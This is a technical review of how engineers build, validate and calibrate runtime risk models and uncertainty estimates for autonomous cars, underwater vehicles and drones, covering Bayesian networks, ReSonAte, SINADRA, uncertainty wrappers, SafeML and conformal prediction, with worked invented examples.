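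Most of the evidence on whether a model is missing anything important comes from experts in the field, who can review its variables, the connections between them and the numbers it uses.

### From the hazard analysis to the runtime model

Engineers usually take the variables from the hazard analysis. In *ReSonAte*, they first describe the system's operation, possible faults, runtime monitors and surroundings. They then identify the hazards and the barriers against them, build the assurance case and draw the bow-tie diagrams from which the software calculates risk.

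For the car at the crossing, part of the trace might look like this:

| Cause in the hazard analysis | Variable in the runtime model | Source during operation |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian approaches the crossing | Pedestrian near | Detector |
| The car ahead brakes | Car ahead brakes | Estimate from the network |
| A parked van hides the pedestrian | None | None |

The last row shows a gap, so the engineers must add a variable or record why the model doesn't need one. They should also trace each variable back to a hazard, because a variable with no hazard behind it may be left over from an earlier design. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* extends the idea to training data by having engineers identify the scenarios that matter for each safety goal and measure how well the data cover them.

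Schneider and colleagues report that researchers have formally traced SINADRA's runtime models to the safety analysis done during development and have applied the models in a logistics system. Such a trace shows that the software includes the known causes, but not that the analysis found every cause.

Converting a bow-tie diagram into a Bayesian network can also expose an omission in the diagram. *Hagenberg Risk Management Process (Part 3)* (Hermann and Lampesberger, 2026) converts bow-ties into Bayesian networks that run during operation. A bow-tie has no outcome for the ordinary case in which nothing goes wrong, but the probabilities in a network must add up to one, so the researchers add an explicit "safe" state. They present their example, a gateway for instant payments, as an illustration of the method, without statistical validation.

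A second, independent analysis gives a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose one team lists 20 causes, another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15 causes, or 80%. If it found 80% of all causes, there are about 25, and the two teams together have listed 23. This estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are unrelated. If the teams miss the same causes, for example because both trained at the same company and neither has driven in snow, the true total is higher.

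Failures in testing can also reveal missing variables. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a chain that runs from a cause, such as insufficient knowledge of the surroundings, to a weakness in the trained model. A particular input triggers the weakness and produces an error, which becomes dangerous if later processing doesn't correct it. Engineers who find a dangerous failure can trace it back to the condition that triggered it and check whether the model represents that condition.

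### Asking experts for probabilities

In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) prefer to have experts draw the arrows in the causal graph but to estimate the probabilities from data, because experts' probability estimates are prone to bias. Rare combinations may have no data, and engineers then have to ask experts for estimates.

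*CausalOps* (Maier, Schlattl and colleagues, 2023) points to BARD, a method for building Bayesian networks through Delphi interviews. In a Delphi process, experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Hermann and Lampesberger's software generates a questionnaire from a Bayesian network, with questions for each probability table, and analyses how much the answers differ before combining them.

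The differences between experts' estimates can be more useful than the average. Suppose five experts estimate how often the car ahead brakes at a crossing when no pedestrian is near, and answer 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12%. The median is 2%, the value in the pedestrian network, and the mean is 4%. The expert who answered 12% may be wrong, or may have been thinking of crossings next to a side road, where cars brake to turn. In the second case, the network lacks a variable, and averaging the answers would hide the omission.

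### Which numbers matter

In sensitivity analysis, engineers change the numbers in a model and record the effect on its output. This helps them decide where better data or further expert review would be worth the effort. In the pedestrian network, the probability of a conflict after no detection is 0.5%, and the controller's limit is 1%. The table shows how much each number must change, with the others fixed, for that probability to reach the limit.

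| Probability | Value used | Value at which the limit is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes without a pedestrian | 2% | 4.6% |
| Braking is too sudden | 20% | 41% |
| Pedestrian near | 10% | 45% |
| Detector finds a pedestrian | 90% | 27% |
| Car ahead brakes for a pedestrian | 40% | Never |

The experts' disagreement about braking without a pedestrian therefore matters a great deal, because at 12% the probability of a conflict is 2.5%, and the car would have to drop back at every crossing. The value in the last row is not worth a long argument, since even 100% would not change the decision.

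Changing one number at a time can miss dangerous combinations. In the pedestrian network, neither rain nor the school takes the probability of a conflict over the limit, but the two together do. Gansch and colleagues therefore also vary conditions in pairs. In their example of a system with two sensors, heavy occlusion (objects largely hidden behind others) multiplies the rate of missed objects by about 4 and dense traffic by almost 10, each compared with its normal state. Together they multiply it by 32.

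None of this tests for missing variables, because a variable that isn't in the model has no number to change.

### Correlation and cause

When a car's wipers are on, the road is probably slippery, but switching the wipers off doesn't dry the road. Suppose it rains 20% of the time, and roads are slippery 90% of the time when it's raining and 5% of the time when it isn't. Suppose also that drivers run their wipers 95% of the time when it's raining, and 2% of the time when it isn't, to clean the windscreen.

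| What is known | Probability of a slippery road |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| The wipers are on | 83% |
| The wipers are off | 6% |
| Someone has switched the wipers off regardless of the weather | 22% |

A correlational model contains only the first three rows. A causal model has an arrow from rain to the road and another from rain to the wipers. To work out the effect of an intervention, an engineer deletes the arrows that lead into the variable that someone has set, because its usual causes no longer determine it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, writes the intervention as "do":

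*P*(slippery | wipers off) = 0.06

*P*(slippery | do(wipers off)) = 0.22

The distinction matters for awareness models even though nobody uses wipers to change the state of the road. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model on cars with human drivers and installs it in a driverless car whose cameras sit outside the windscreen. The car has no reason to use its wipers, so they stay off. The model estimates a 6% chance of a slippery road when the true figure is 22%, and the car may leave too little room to stop. The model was accurate on the data from human drivers because they turn on their wipers when it rains, which the driverless car doesn't do.

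Gansch and colleagues show how the same mistake can lead to a harmful safety measure. Their invented camera system misses 5.5% of objects. The probabilities they supply give these results for image brightness:

| Brightness | Misses in images that have it | Misses if engineers impose it on all images |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Bright images have the fewest misses because most of them come from sunny days, when objects are easier to detect. An engineer who relied on this correlation would brighten the images, but in the researchers' example this raises the miss rate to 5.66%. Shifting the images towards medium brightness reduces it to 5.39%.

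The causal calculation gives the better answer here only because the network includes the weather. Without that variable, brightness and detection would be the only two nodes, imposing high brightness would appear to give 4.8%, and the causal method would lead to the wrong recommendation. Maier and colleagues point out that a graph isn't causal by default. Reading its arrows as causes is a strong assumption that must be justified by knowledge of the field.

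Causal models can also correct the ranking of risk factors. A fault tree treats its basic causes as independent, and in the two-sensor example it ranks occlusion third out of four conditions by its effect on missed objects. The network ranks it first, because dense traffic both hides objects and impairs the second sensor. Some of that importance is only correlation. Misses are 60% rarer when nothing hides an object, but preventing occlusion would reduce them by only 49%, because dense traffic would still impair the second sensor. The network also shows that almost all of traffic's effect on misses comes through the second sensor, so improving the first sensor's handling of hidden objects would do little about dense traffic. All these results are calculated from invented data, and Gansch and colleagues leave validation on a real system to future work.

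### Structural causal world models

Learned world models' predictions of what follows from an action can seem causal, but Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that recorded data contain the outcomes only of actions that someone took. Human drivers slow down where they expect children, so a model trained on their driving could associate low speed with danger. Accuracy on similar data wouldn't reveal the mistake, and Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety. According to Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

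*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four co-authors, 2026) proposes a model that people can read and machines can check. The model combines causal relations, probabilities and explicit constraints to represent the conditions, both in the surroundings and inside the system, under which operation is safe. In a structural causal model, an equation gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a random term for everything else. For instance, tyre grip might depend on water, tyre wear and a random term.

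An invented example shows how such a model can infer something that no sensor measures. A car brakes normally and a wheel slips. The road may be wet or the tyres may be worn:

| Road | Tyres | Probability beforehand | Chance of a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Good | 85.5% | 1% |
| Wet | Good | 9.5% | 30% |
| Dry | Worn | 4.5% | 20% |
| Wet | Worn | 0.5% | 60% |

After the slip, the probability of a wet road rises from 10% to 64%, and the probability that the car's tyres are worn rises from 5% to 24%. When a second car, with good tyres, reports a slip on the same stretch, the probability of a wet road rises to 98%. The probability that the first car's tyres are worn falls to 10%, because the wet road now explains the first slip. The same evidence therefore changes the model's estimates of both the surroundings and the car itself.

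Engineers can then derive a monitor from a constraint in the model. At 25 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and 80 m of clear road, the car can stop in time only if it can brake at 4.6 m/s² or more. In the causal equations, the achievable braking rate depends on the brakes, the tyres and the water on the road, so software has to monitor all three or engineers have to guarantee them in advance. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the monitor would require the car to slow to 23.4 m/s.

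An ordinary Bayesian network can make the inference about the wet road, and Gansch and colleagues' causal networks can also calculate the effects of interventions. Both approaches rely on experts to supply the causal structure. Gansch and colleagues use theirs during development to find the conditions that contribute most to failures. Zou and colleagues add the constraints that define safe operation, so that engineers can trace a hazard to a requirement and refine that requirement for a particular context. Structural equations are also better suited to questions about a single event, such as whether this car would have slipped on new tyres.

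In Zou (2026), *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, one of the researchers gives a practical reason for putting all this in a shared model. Perception software, planners, simulators, monitors and safety cases may each contain a different interpretation of uncertainty or acceptable risk. For example, a simulator's threshold for fog might be 50 metres of visibility, while the monitor's is 100 metres.

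Zou and colleagues use driving examples to illustrate how to analyze hazards and derive requirements. They only propose the model as a basis for monitoring during operation and for verifying probabilistic guarantees. The approach looks promising for making assumptions visible, but the examples do not show that a vehicle with such a model has fewer accidents.

### Hazards that the model does not represent

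Risk estimates are calibrated if events with an estimated probability of 1% happen 1% of the time. A calibrated model can still omit a hazard. Suppose a parked van hides the kerb at one crossing in ten. The chance of a conflict is 5.5% at those crossings and 0.5% at the others, which makes 1% on average. A model with no variable for the van estimates 1% everywhere and is perfectly calibrated across all crossings, but its estimate is far too low wherever a van hides the kerb.

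Ma and colleagues argue that better calibration can't recover a hazard that a model doesn't represent. Once the model has discarded information about what the van hides, a later risk calculation can't reliably reconstruct it. They also observe that the most likely future may be harmless while a less likely one should determine the action. They propose training models to preserve whatever could change a decision. To test this, developers can remove a possible future, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind the van, and check whether the preferred action changes, but they can only do this for futures that somebody has thought of.

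Ma and colleagues also want the model to indicate the limits of its knowledge. At a left turn with a blocked view, a car without enough evidence could creep forward to see more, wait, or abandon the turn. This is a better reply to the missing-variable problem, because a single variable, "the part of the road that the car can't see", covers a child, a dog and a cyclist without listing them. Such general variables don't cover every hazard, since spilled oil can lie in full view. The proposal is also conceptual so far, and they list how to evaluate it as an open problem.

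### Models too large to review

Adding variables makes omissions less likely but review harder. A network with 20 variables has 190 pairs of variables, and reviewers have to consider whether one directly influences the other in each pair. At five minutes per pair, that takes about 16 hours. A network with 200 variables has 19,900 pairs, which take almost 1,700 hours. Maier and colleagues propose managing a causal model as a product that people maintain and improve throughout its use, so some of this work would recur.

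Reusable parts can reduce the effort of reviewing causal models. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) adds ways to divide causal models into self-contained modules, and proves that such models can represent sets whose members change, as when vehicles enter and leave a scene. Engineers could then review the model of one vehicle and reuse it for every other vehicle. They would still have to examine how the vehicles affect each other.

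AI could also do part of the construction. Gansch and colleagues suggest that algorithms could learn parts of the causal graph from data, or check parts that experts have drawn. Ma and colleagues suggest that language models could propose hazards, such as a hidden pedestrian, whose consequences a world model would then simulate. A language model's explanation of why a hazard might occur isn't evidence of how often it does, and Ma and colleagues add that the probability still has to come from observations or calibrated predictions.

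A theorem gives reason to think that capable AI systems contain usable causal knowledge. The theorem, explained in *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, applies to agents that keep making near-optimal decisions when their surroundings change. Under certain assumptions, someone who can query such an agent's decisions across enough changes can recover the causal graph of the variables that affect its success. But to apply the theorem to an awareness model, engineers would first have to establish that the agent copes with all those changes, which is much of what they wanted to find out.

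Somebody also has to check what the AI produces. A second AI system may have the same gaps as the first, especially if both learned from the same text. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) demonstrates a more objective check on 1,300 small artificial problems. An AI system receives data from a hidden causal model, including data from interventions, and must write rules that could have produced them. A program confirms that the rules are valid and contain no loops, then runs them on interventions that the AI system hasn't seen. It scores how the rules behave, so two differently written answers can both be right.

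A similar check on a road model would need data from real interventions, such as braking tests on deliberately wetted surfaces, and the results would be harder to interpret. Every variable in Batzoglou's problems is true or false, and the data include all of them, so a high score does not show that an AI system would notice a missing variable.

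## Controlled experiments on risk estimates and uncertainty estimates

Expert review can show that a risk model contains sensible variables, but its probabilities may still be wrong. In a controlled experiment, engineers choose the conditions, run the system many times and compare the estimated risk with what happens. Most of these experiments take place in simulators, such as the driving simulator CARLA, because disabling a real car's cameras in traffic to measure how often it crashes would be too dangerous.

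Some experiments test the estimate itself, and others test only the behaviour that results from it. A car with a poor risk estimate may finish every run without a crash because its emergency brake compensates for the errors, while one with an excellent estimate may crash because its brakes are weak. Wang and colleagues' survey of 163 works on world models therefore separates results about a model's predictions from results about plans, behaviour and actual operation.

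### From a bow-tie diagram to a collision rate

The most detailed test of a whole risk model is the test of *ReSonAte*, which calculates a collision rate from a bow-tie diagram while the vehicle is moving. In the diagram, paths lead from causes, called threats, through barriers to the top event, and then through more barriers to the consequences. The top event is the moment when the vehicle loses control of a hazard. Each threat has a frequency and each barrier has a probability of success. Both can depend on the current faults, the surroundings and the outputs of the vehicle's monitors.

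The driving example has two threats, a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The barrier against both is a neural network that plans the car's path and speed from camera images. If it fails, the car approaches the obstruction too fast, which is the top event. An emergency brake that uses radar is the last barrier before a collision. With threat frequencies *r*₁ and *r*₂, and success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the network and *p*₃ for the brake, the collision rate is

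*R* = [*r*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *p*₂)] × (1 − *p*₃).

The table uses invented probabilities and assumes one threat per minute in total:

| Current state | Network fails | Brake fails | Collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, no faults | 5% | 10% | 0.005 |
| Dirt on a camera | 30% | 10% | 0.030 |
| Radar broken | 5% | 100% | 0.050 |
| Dirt on a camera, heavy rain | 40% | 25% | 0.100 |

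The chance of at least one collision in *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*Rt*), which is 9.5% for one minute in the last row.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently once the state is known. Rain can weaken both the cameras and the radar without making the calculation wrong, because the state includes rain. But if no variable represents a shared cause of failure, the calculated rate is too low.

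The researchers measured the barrier probabilities in 300 simulated scenarios with a slow or stopped vehicle ahead. They simulated one threat at a time so that they could attribute each failure to the right barrier. They also applied the results to pedestrians, since the network had seemed about equally good at recognising pedestrians and vehicles. For a yes-or-no condition such as "the left camera is blurred", they used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the failure probability as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) if the barrier fails in *k* of *n* runs. Twelve failures in 30 runs give 41%, and no failures give 3% instead of an unjustified zero.

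The network's success depends on seven variables: blur and blockage for each of three cameras, and a score for how unusual the scene looks. The six yes-or-no variables alone have 64 combinations, too many to measure with 300 runs. The researchers therefore measured each variable's effect separately and combined the effects as though the variables were independent. Like the shortcut for Bayesian networks, this can give wrong results for combinations, such as three blurred cameras at once.

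### The driving experiment

To test the estimates, the researchers drove the simulated car through 46 scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water. They made some images too bright, blurred others and covered 15% to 30% of some with black pixels to imitate a blocked lens. In one run, they raised the brightness after 27 seconds, and the car crashed 11 seconds later.

In six scenes with increasingly bad weather and faults, each run 20 times, the average estimated collision rate rose with the number of collisions. Across all 608 runs, the estimates also correlated strongly with the collisions, but estimates above one collision per minute were too high.

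The researchers compared the changing estimate with a constant rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average over all the runs. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed results. The changing estimate scored −709.8 and the constant rate −740.7, a difference of 30.9, which is far too large to be chance. Spread over 608 runs, however, the changing estimate made the typical result only about 5% more probable than the constant rate did. It left most of the variation between runs unexplained, and much of that variation was probably luck that no model could predict.

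The constant rate had an unfair advantage because the researchers calculated it from the same collisions it was used to predict. A constant that engineers had chosen beforehand would have scored worse. But any constant is a weak baseline. The experiment did not include a rule with two rates, one for good conditions and one for rain or a faulty camera, which might have achieved much of the same improvement.

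The test was also favourable to ReSonAte in other ways. The software received the exact weather settings from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to estimate the rain. The researchers also seem to have used a few of the 46 weather scenes to estimate the barrier probabilities. The simulated car was extremely unsafe, with 0.829 collisions per minute, or a 56% chance of crashing in any given minute. The experiment therefore shows that the estimate can rank dangerous situations for a car that crashes often, but not whether it is accurate for a car that crashes once in many thousands of hours.

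The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs increased the time for one processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a powerful desktop computer with four graphics processors. A car travelling at 25 m/s would cover 0.6 m per cycle without the monitors and 5.4 m with them. For their plots of the estimated rate, the researchers averaged the last 20 estimates to smooth out noise. At 0.217 seconds per cycle, those estimates span more than four seconds of driving, so a car that acted on the smoothed rate would take that long to fully register a sudden danger.

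### The underwater experiment

The same researchers applied ReSonAte to a simulated underwater vehicle with six thrusters that follows a pipeline and has to avoid obstacles. An obstacle closer than 30 m is a threat, and one closer than 5 m is the top event. They estimated the barrier probabilities from 350 simulations with obstacles 0.5 to 10 m across and random failures of one thruster.

In the published run, that thruster's efficiency falls to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rises to 25%. The control software then redistributes the work among the thrusters, and the estimate falls to 15%. Both changes are in the right direction, but there is no evidence on whether 15% of vehicles in this condition would collide. The researchers were still comparing estimates with outcomes over many runs when they published.

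### Experiments with SINADRA

SINADRA, the framework that infers other road users' intentions with a Bayesian network, had a narrower driving test. In CARLA, Reich and colleagues used its software to estimate the risk that a vehicle ahead would brake. They presented this as an example of how to use the component, and Schneider and colleagues call the implementation a proof of concept. The implementation shows that the four steps, from recognising the situation to calculating the risk, work together as a program. Testing the estimate would require comparing it with how often vehicles brake in each situation.

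Such a comparison needs a lot of data even for one situation. In the earlier pedestrian example, the network gave a 2.4% probability of braking when the detector reported nothing. To confirm that figure to within half a percentage point, engineers would need about 3,600 approaches to the crossing without a detection. They would need a similar effort for every other situation class.

*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* reports that, with SINADRA's predictions, the controller drove less conservatively and caused no additional safety violations. This supports the main promise of dynamic risk management, that a vehicle can perform better without becoming less safe. It is weaker evidence that the predictions are accurate, because an emergency braking assistant takes over whenever the car violates a constraint. If the predictions were half as high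 as they should be, the assistant might have to act in 2% of cases instead of the intended 1%, and the car could still avoid every collision. Counting the assistant's interventions would reveal the error. The manufacturer has a reason to count them anyway, since the manufacturer, or possibly the customer, sets how often the assistant is permitted to intervene.

### The 2025 study of causal risk analysis

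In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance of the Munich research institute fortiss use a Bayesian network to calculate how far engineers can trust a self-parking car's object detector in the current conditions. The network combines information about the car's surroundings with three kinds of evidence from development.

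One kind of evidence is the coverage of relevant scenarios in the training data, which the study measures as the number of times they appear divided by the total number of samples. This ratio can be misleading on its own. If 9,000 of 10,000 images show relevant scenarios but all 9,000 show the same rainy car park, the ratio is 90% even though the data cover very few of the relevant scenarios. Another kind of evidence is the variability of the detector's outputs. Monte Carlo dropout runs the detector several times on the same image, each time with a random selection of its neurons switched off. If the outputs differ widely, the detector's uncertainty is high. The remaining kind of evidence is the adequacy of the tests.

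The researchers ran the network in CARLA while a program changed the weather. The network used the weather, road type and car's speed to produce a changing confidence value. The study did not compare that value with the detector's actual mistakes or with a simpler method, and it did not measure whether the car parked more safely. It shows only that the calculation can run inside a control loop, although the word "quantification" in the title might suggest more.

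A by-product of the study shows why such a comparison matters. The researchers used a rule-learning program to refine the limits of the operational design domain from simulation data. Two of the published rules set the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle. Within those limits, one rule puts a car outside the domain above 43.79 km/h, while the other puts it inside the domain above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. At 60 km/h in dry weather, both rules apply and contradict each other. An engineer can spot this contradiction in a list of seven rules but would probably miss it among thousands.

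### Calibration

All of these risk models depend on perception, so they need to account for perception errors. In *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management*, Schleiß, Zafar and colleagues (2024) identify precise and trustworthy uncertainty estimates as a major factor in how useful a dynamically managed system can be.

The basic test of an uncertainty estimate is calibration, which means that about 90% of the outputs with a confidence score of 0.9 should be correct. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of research, notes that nobody knows the true uncertainty of a single output. Engineers can therefore only compare groups of estimates with the share of correct outputs in each group.

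The following invented detector produces 10,000 outputs:

| Average score | Outputs | Share that are right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 93% | 2 points |
| 0.75 | 3,000 | 70% | 5 points |
| 0.55 | 1,000 | 35% | 20 points |

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes two ways to reduce such a table to one number. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of outputs:

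0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.7 percentage points.

The maximum calibration error is the largest difference, 20 points. The first figure looks acceptable only because the detector rarely gives low scores. But low scores are common in difficult scenes, where the risk model most depends on a reliable estimate.

Neither figure distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, although only overconfidence is likely to make a car drive too fast. Estimates can also be well calibrated without being useful. A detector that is right 80% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the car decide when to slow down. The most serious gap for safety is that a detector scores only the objects it reports. A pedestrian it misses has no score, so that error doesn't appear in the table.

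Engineers can often correct a poorly calibrated detector without retraining it. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw output by a constant before converting it to a probability. With a constant of 1.5, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes about 0.88. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the detector gets no better at separating right outputs from wrong ones. As *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* notes, methods like this need a dataset that wasn't used in training. How well the correction works therefore depends on how closely that dataset matches conditions on the road.

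The labels used as correct answers may also be wrong. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* mentions an extreme case, called ontological uncertainty, in which even the reference data omit some aspect of the surroundings.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A detector's own score depends mostly on the image, but engineers often know more than the image shows. The uncertainty wrapper described earlier, an additional model around the detector, uses this knowledge. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains its two parts. A scope model checks whether the system is being used where its developers intended, for example by comparing a car's GPS position with the permitted area. A quality model estimates the error rate from conditions such as rain and darkness. The wrapper combines both results into one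 uncertainty estimate.

The quality model is usually a decision tree, which sorts test images into groups using simple questions about the conditions. If the detector got 12 of the 200 images in the group "dark and raining" wrong, the error rate is 6%. Since 200 images are only a sample, a careful engineer would use an upper limit, which is about 10% at 95% confidence. In a group of 20 images with one error, the measured rate is 5% but the upper limit is about 22%. More questions make the groups more specific but also smaller, so each group needs a larger margin. This may partly explain the high uncertainties that Schneider and colleagues report.

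The tree also creates sudden jumps in the estimated error rate. If the boundary between two groups is at 100 m of visibility, the estimate might be 3% at 101 m and 12% at 99 m. A car driving through patchy fog could then keep braking and accelerating even though the fog hardly changes. The 2022 study examines ways to make these transitions more gradual.

Jöckel and Kläs had earlier compared wrappers with deep ensembles, in which several separately trained networks process the same image and their disagreement indicates uncertainty. They concluded that wrappers are particularly beneficial in less than ideal conditions, such as when training data are scarce. This makes sense because a wrapper adds information about the conditions, whereas the ensemble's networks may all have learned from the same inadequate images.

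*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extended the method to sequences of images. The study used a German collection of 39,209 images in 1,307 series, each showing one traffic sign as a car approaches it. The researchers added nine kinds of defects, including rain, haze, motion blur and dirt on the lens. They took realistic combinations of defects from historical weather records and kept the combination the same throughout each series.

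Each series has about 30 images of the same sign under the same defects, so the errors within a series are related. The study's sample size is therefore in some respects closer to 1,307 series than to 39,209 images.

### Distance from the training data

SafeML measures how far the input is from the training data and, unlike an uncertainty wrapper, does not need engineers to list conditions in advance. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva et al., 2025) describes how it works on a drone. The software compares a sliding window of camera images with a reference set from the training data, and the greater the difference, the lower the confidence in the detector. Engineers assign responses to different levels of confidence, such as a cautious manoeuvre or a warning to the operator.

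One simple measure of difference is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 20% of the training images are darker than a certain level but 90% of the recent ones are, the gap is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software can calculate this gap during operation, when nobody is labelling the images, because it doesn't need the correct answers.

But the distance does not directly measure the error rate. Autumn leaves may change the images considerably without affecting the detection of people, while a thin film of water on the lens may ruin detection but barely change the images. Engineers have to measure how errors increase with this distance, and can do this only for the kinds of change they test. A sliding window also reacts slowly. A window of 50 images at ten per second covers five seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 125 m. One pedestrian in a strange costume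 would hardly affect the distance calculated over the whole window.

Nikolaou and colleagues also used DeepKnowledge, a tool that examines the activity of the detector's neurons instead of the images alone. In their search-and-rescue system, SINADRA uses the resulting uncertainty to estimate how serious it would be if the drone missed a person. If the estimate is high, the drone searches the area again.

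One test used a detection threshold of 90% uncertainty. At a high altitude, the uncertainty exceeded the threshold, so the drone descended. The uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and the search was 99.8% accurate. If the uncertainty were a probability of error, only about a quarter of the results should have been right. The figure is therefore an index that rises and falls with the difficulty of the scene, and a risk model that used it as a probability would be badly wrong.

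The test also does not show how much the method helped. Nikolaou and colleagues do not report accuracy at the higher altitude, and they describe only one scenario. A drone that always flew low might have found just as many people, although it would have covered the area more slowly. To show the benefit of the uncertainty estimate, an experiment would have to compare drones that descend when the estimated uncertainty is high with drones that descend equally often at random.

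The same project also tested SafeDrones, a self-awareness model that estimates the probability that a drone will fail. The battery of one of three drones overheated, and its charge dropped from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without the model, the drone returned to base for a new battery. With it, the drone kept flying and finished its task after about 510 seconds, which raised its availability from 80% to 91%.

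The drone kept flying because it was allowed to continue until its estimated probability of failure reached 90%, which happened at about the time the mission ended. If that estimate was accurate, nine out of ten drones in the same condition would have failed by then. Either the estimate was much too pessimistic, or the higher availability came from accepting a very large risk, and we can't tell which from one successful flight. The risk might be worth taking in a search for survivors, but the test measured only the benefit of continuing to fly.

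### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. This guarantee is mathematically proven, and the method works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. It needs a calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers that the model didn't see in training.

For example, a camera system might estimate the distance to a pedestrian. Engineers collect 99 calibration cases and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 m, the software adds and subtracts 1.8 m from every new estimate. An estimate of 30 m becomes a range from 28.2 to 31.8 m, and the method guarantees that the range contains the true distance at least 90% of the time.

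The proof needs only one assumption, that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. This means that putting all 100 cases in a different order wouldn't change how probable they are. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 90 smallest is 90% (leaving aside ties, which can only increase it). In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted error probability α, the software uses the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up:

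*P*(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α.

This probability is an average over everything that can vary, including the choice of calibration cases. It doesn't apply separately to each kind of weather. Say that rain fell in 10% of the calibration cases, and that the error is below 1.8 m in 95% of dry cases but only 45% of rainy ones. The average is the promised 90%:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

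If the car then operates in a month when 40% of the cases are rainy, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75.

On a day of constant rain, the range contains the true distance only 45% of the time. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption no longer holds, and the software keeps adding 1.8 m.

Engineers can calibrate separately for rain, which might give a range of plus or minus 4.5 m, but the car must then recognise when it is raining. If it recognises rain nine times out of ten and otherwise uses the dry range, coverage in rain is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.45 ≈ 86%. This is far better than the 45% achieved with the dry range alone, but still below the guaranteed 90%.

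Exchangeability can also fail in good weather. Successive images from one drive resemble each other, so a thousand images from ten drives contain much less information than a thousand images from a thousand drives. If the car slows down whenever the range is wide, it also changes which situations it meets next, so calibration recordings from another driver contain a different mixture of cases.

The guard described earlier could allow for measurement errors of up to 3 m, but its proof required every error to stay within that limit. A range with 99.9% coverage would not meet this requirement, because at ten estimates per second, a value would fall outside the range every 100 seconds on average.

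*ReSonAte* uses the same mathematics to detect when conditions have changed, in the monitor that scores how unusual a scene looks. A neural network compresses and reconstructs each image, which works poorly for images unlike those in its training set. The software calculates a value *p*, roughly the share of calibration images with a reconstruction error at least as large. If the new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Many small values in a row therefore suggest that the new images are not exchangeable with the calibration images.

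To combine this evidence, the software keeps a running total. In one version, the total starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by 0.5/√*p* for each image. An image with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and one with *p* = 0.64 reduces it by more than a third. If the images are exchangeable, the total does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. Three images in a row with *p* = 0.01 raise it from 1 to 125, which is strong evidence of a change.

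The researchers trained the network on 6,000 simulated images in clear and rainy weather. The monitor then detected excessively bright scenes with an F1 score of 98%, which accounts for both missed changes and false alarms. A monitor like this can reveal that the conformal guarantee may no longer hold, but can't restore the guarantee. It may also raise alarms in ordinary driving, where neighbouring images are too similar to be strictly exchangeable.

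### Language models that interpret scenes

A language model that can process images could interpret scenes that a detector's fixed categories don't cover, such as a police officer waving traffic around a fallen tree. Its output can also include a statement of confidence in words, which could serve as an easily obtained uncertainty estimate. This statement needs the same tests as a detector's score because it is also a model output.

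In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) review research on this ability, which they call metacognition. They cite work in which language models expressed calibrated confidence, and find rudimentary self-monitoring in current systems. They also report the objection that such behaviour could come from sophisticated pattern recognition rather than a real representation of the model's own knowledge. For a safety engineer, this dispute matters less than whether a model's low confidence coincides with its errors.

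The review lists three problems with current tests, each of which would affect a machine that relies on the answers. The results can depend on how a question is worded, so rewording the prompt might change the model's confidence even though the scene is the same. The test questions may have been in the training data, which makes a model look better informed about its limits than it is. Results from one context also may not hold in another, so good calibration on written questions is poor evidence of good calibration on photographs of a wet road at night.

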